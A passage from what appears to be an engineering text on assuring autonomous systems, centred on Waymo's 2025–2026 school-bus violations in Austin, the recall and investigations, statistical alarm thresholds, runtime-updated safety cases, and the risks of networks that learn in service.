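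A restriction works only if the team knows what triggers the fault and can avoid it. The deadlock that stopped Remote Agent depended on a coincidence of timing that nobody could schedule around, so the project could only make a recurrence less likely by keeping the second flight short. A restricted scenario also needs testing, as the planner's timeouts in the two-day scenario showed. Because the shuttle has to run for years, not the few days of an experiment, a restriction mainly gives its developers time to test a repair properly.

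### School buses in Austin

In 2025, a Waymo update broke a behaviour that the company had not meant to change. Texas drivers must stop for a school bus showing its stop signals and stay stopped. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) explains that its cars have a feature to keep them from blocking priority vehicles, including buses. The release of 20 August, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, changed how the software predicts what other road users will do. With the new predictions, the software sometimes calculated that a car waiting for a school bus was in the way, and the car drove on while the bus's lights were still flashing.

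The feature was old and had not caused this problem before. Tracing the prediction software to every decision that uses predictions could have led engineers to the school-bus claim, but only if someone had recorded that link.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 22 September 2025 | First event that Waymo later attributes to the fault |
| 17 October | The regulator NHTSA opens an investigation |
| 30 October | Waymo decides on a repair outside its normal release schedule |
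| 5–17 November | Waymo installs the repair in stages |
| 20 November | Austin's school district demands a halt during school-run hours |
| 2 December | Waymo decides to conduct a recall |
| 12 January 2026 | A car passes a bus after a remote assistant's wrong answer |
| 23 January | The NTSB announces an investigation |
| 6 November | NHTSA opens a query into whether the recall worked |

#### Why the counts differ

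Waymo's recall report lists 12 citations between 25 September and 14 November. The Austin Independent School District (Austin ISD) counted 19 violations, or 1.5 a week, in its letter to the company, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025). Both figures can be right, because Waymo counted only citations it attributed to this fault, while the district counted every violation its cameras recorded. The district's count also starts on 19 August, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles* (2025), about a month before most cars had the faulty release. Some early violations may therefore have had another cause, which the repair would not have removed.

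The district complained that five of the 19 violations came after Waymo said in a letter of 5 November that updates were in place. These five do not show that the repair failed, because the last of them was on 14 November and Waymo was still installing the software until the 17th.

Later events are stronger evidence. Fox Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars illegally moving past school buses in Texas* (2025) quotes the district's account of a violation on 1 December, when the bus had been stopped with its lights flashing for nearly a minute. School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* puts the total at 24 by mid-January, although Education Week (2026) gives 23. Unless the district found some older violations late, four or five happened after the repair was complete.

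The federal files differ on smaller points too. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), which opened the investigation, estimated the fleet at 2,000 vehicles, while the recall covered 3,067. That file concerns a car in Atlanta on 22 September, the date of the first event in Waymo's chronology, but neither document identifies the two as the same event. Waymo announced the recall on 5 December, as Bloomberg Government's *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents* (2025) reported that day. One listing, *Vehicle may pass a stopped school bus* (2025), gives 8 December as the date NHTSA received the report, but the report is dated 10 December. The cars had received the new software weeks before any of these December dates, so the recall did not change how they drove.

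#### What the repair missed

On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car with no passengers was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus in Austin. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account, reports the car queried a remote assistant in Michigan about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five human drivers also passed the bus.

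The November repair may have worked as designed that morning. It stopped the software from prioritizing the bus's progress over staying still, but a wrong answer from a person could produce the same violation. Regression tests therefore need to cover the whole claim, that the car stays stopped until the bus switches off its signals, and every way it could fail, including through bad human advice.

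A staged release would probably not have exposed the remaining problem either. Suppose Waymo had first installed the repair in a tenth of its Austin cars for two weeks, and the repair had done nothing. At 1.5 violations a week across the fleet, those cars would have averaged 0.3 violations in that time, with a 74% chance of none. Small early stages can reveal frequent faults, but the team needs repeated tests with a real bus on a closed track to find a rare one.

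#### The response

The district wanted Waymo's cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3:00 to 7:00 p.m. until the company could guarantee they would obey the law. On 24 November, Topka (2025), NHTSA's head of defects investigation, asked Waymo in *School Bus Follow Up Austin* whether it had complied and whether it would file a recall. CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* reports that Waymo refused to stop operating during those hours.

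Waymo argued that none of its cars had hit anyone, that they handle thousands of school-bus encounters a week, and that human drivers in Austin had been committing more than 10,000 of these violations a year. If Waymo had suspended service, some passengers would also have switched to human drivers, who commit the same violations. But the human total is hard to interpret without knowing how many encounters it came from. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA asked Waymo for its own number of encounters and for its procedures for grounding the fleet or restricting service after an incident.

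Waymo knew the cause by 30 October and needed another 18 days to finish installing the repair. Restricting driving during school-run hours, or around stopped buses, would have reduced the risk immediately and left more time for testing. The Remote Agent board's reasoning supports such a restriction, because Waymo knew the trigger and could often have avoided it.

The case is still open. NHTSA is examining 2,895 vehicles because most of the incidents it identified happened after the repair was complete, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026), a Reuters report of 9 November. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* (2026) reports that this recall query began on 6 November. Waymo says it has made significant improvements and has received no citations since March 2026.

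A recall query is a set of questions and does not establish that the repair failed. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), a blog post about the filing, notes that NHTSA keeps the total confidential. A majority of later incidents does not mean that the cars got worse, because the faulty release was in wide use for about two months before the repair, whereas NHTSA's investigation stayed open for almost a year afterwards. The rate of violations could have fallen substantially, but they clearly did not stop. The NTSB's separate investigation could last into early 2027.

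### Warning signs and thresholds

A leading indicator is a measurement that can reveal growing danger before anyone is hurt, such as near misses, hard braking or traffic violations. Waymo's monitoring detected the event of 22 September, which brought no citation, and a rising rate of such events then led its engineers to the cause. Waymo would have missed both the event and the trend if it had tracked only injuries.

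Reporting rules concentrate on crashes. When a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica on 23 January 2026, causing minor injuries, Waymo told NHTSA the same day and filed the required report five days later (NHTSA, 2026). Passing a school bus without hitting anyone does not trigger such a report, and NHTSA learned of the Atlanta case from the media. FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times* (2025) explains that bus drivers in Austin had reported nothing, and the district found the violations only when the Atlanta case prompted it to review its video. A lack of complaints is therefore weak evidence that a system is operating safely, and a team should search its own recordings for violations.

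It should also decide in advance how many events will lead to a restriction. Suppose a company with Austin's rate of 1.5 violations a week expects a repair to cut this to 0.15. It could set this rule: if three or more violations occur in a four-week period, the cars stop operating during school-run hours until engineers have found the cause. If violations are independent and *m* is the number expected in four weeks, then:

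probability of an alarm = 1 − e^(−*m*) × (1 + *m* + *m*²/2)

| How well the repair works | Violations per week | *m* | Probability of an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| As intended | 0.15 | 0.6 | 2.3% |
| Halves the rate | 0.75 | 3 | 58% |
| Not at all | 1.5 | 6 | 94% |

The chance of a false alarm is 2.3% per period, or about 19% over a school year of nine periods. A threshold of two would detect a failed repair more often, but would raise the chance of a false alarm to 12% per period. The company also has to adjust the threshold for exposure. If its fleet doubled, the same threshold would produce false alarms in 12% of periods, so a rate per bus encounter is better than a rate per week.

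This invented rule might have raised an alarm in Austin. If five violations occurred in the eight weeks from 18 November to 12 January, one of the two four-week periods must have contained at least three. The Washington Times (2025) reported on 12 December that officials had already pointed to at least three since the repair. Education Week's total implies only four violations, which could have been split two and two without raising an alarm, so whether a fleet keeps running can depend on a disputed count.

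Waiting for counts to build up is too slow a response to the most dangerous events. In one Austin video, a car drove past a bus moments after a student crossed in front of the car, while the student was still in the road. One such event should be enough to restrict operation until the company can explain it.

### Safety cases linked to live evidence

A safety case on paper stays the same after an event in operation, such as a car passing a school bus. Abeywickrama and colleagues propose that monitors in the working system update it. The monitors would reopen a claim if one of its assumptions failed or if its confidence score, which they would also track, fell below a threshold such as 0.95. Engineers would then estimate the cost of new evidence for each reopened claim and decide whether it needs a proof, a simulation or a manual review.

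Most of this is still a proposal. Abeywickrama and colleagues have demonstrated only the part that applies before release, on an illustrative example of a robot that inspects a nuclear store. Their program takes results from PRISM, a model checker that calculates probabilities, and automatically rewrites the corresponding part of the safety case when those results change. Engineers still have to link the other model checker's results by hand. Change boards, staged installation and monitoring of fleet events are already in use, although Austin shows that they do not guarantee a successful repair.

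Live evidence also depends on the system detecting its own failures. If a car's software does not recognise a school bus, its log contains no school-bus event, and the confidence score stays high. The district's cameras were valuable because they did not rely on Waymo's software.

### Learning in operation

Engineers can improve a neural network by collecting data in operation, training a new version on the ground and testing it before release. Hobbs and colleagues note that training a spacecraft controller takes thousands to millions of simulations, and their framework uses results from orbit to correct the simulations. Retraining invalidates many old test results, but the new version does not change while the team tests it.

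A network that keeps learning in service does not give the team a fixed version to test. If the shuttle's network changed every night and its regression tests took three days, each version would be replaced before its tests finished. If each of ten shuttles learned from its own journeys, the team would soon have ten different networks to assess. Rolling back would also be difficult, because a harmful change might have built up over weeks.

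None of the Austin violations that Waymo said were its fault ended in a collision. Software trained only on its progress and collisions could learn from these events that passing a stopped school bus is harmless and saves time.

Abeywickrama and colleagues cite ENTRUST, a method that combines verification before release and in operation for systems that can alter their own configuration. Such systems are easier to assure when they choose among settings that engineers have modelled than when they change thousands of network parameters. A fixed monitor and fallback can limit the damage from bad learning, but a network that gets worse will need the fallback more often. For the shuttle, it is sensible to record data on the road and do all the learning off the vehicle.
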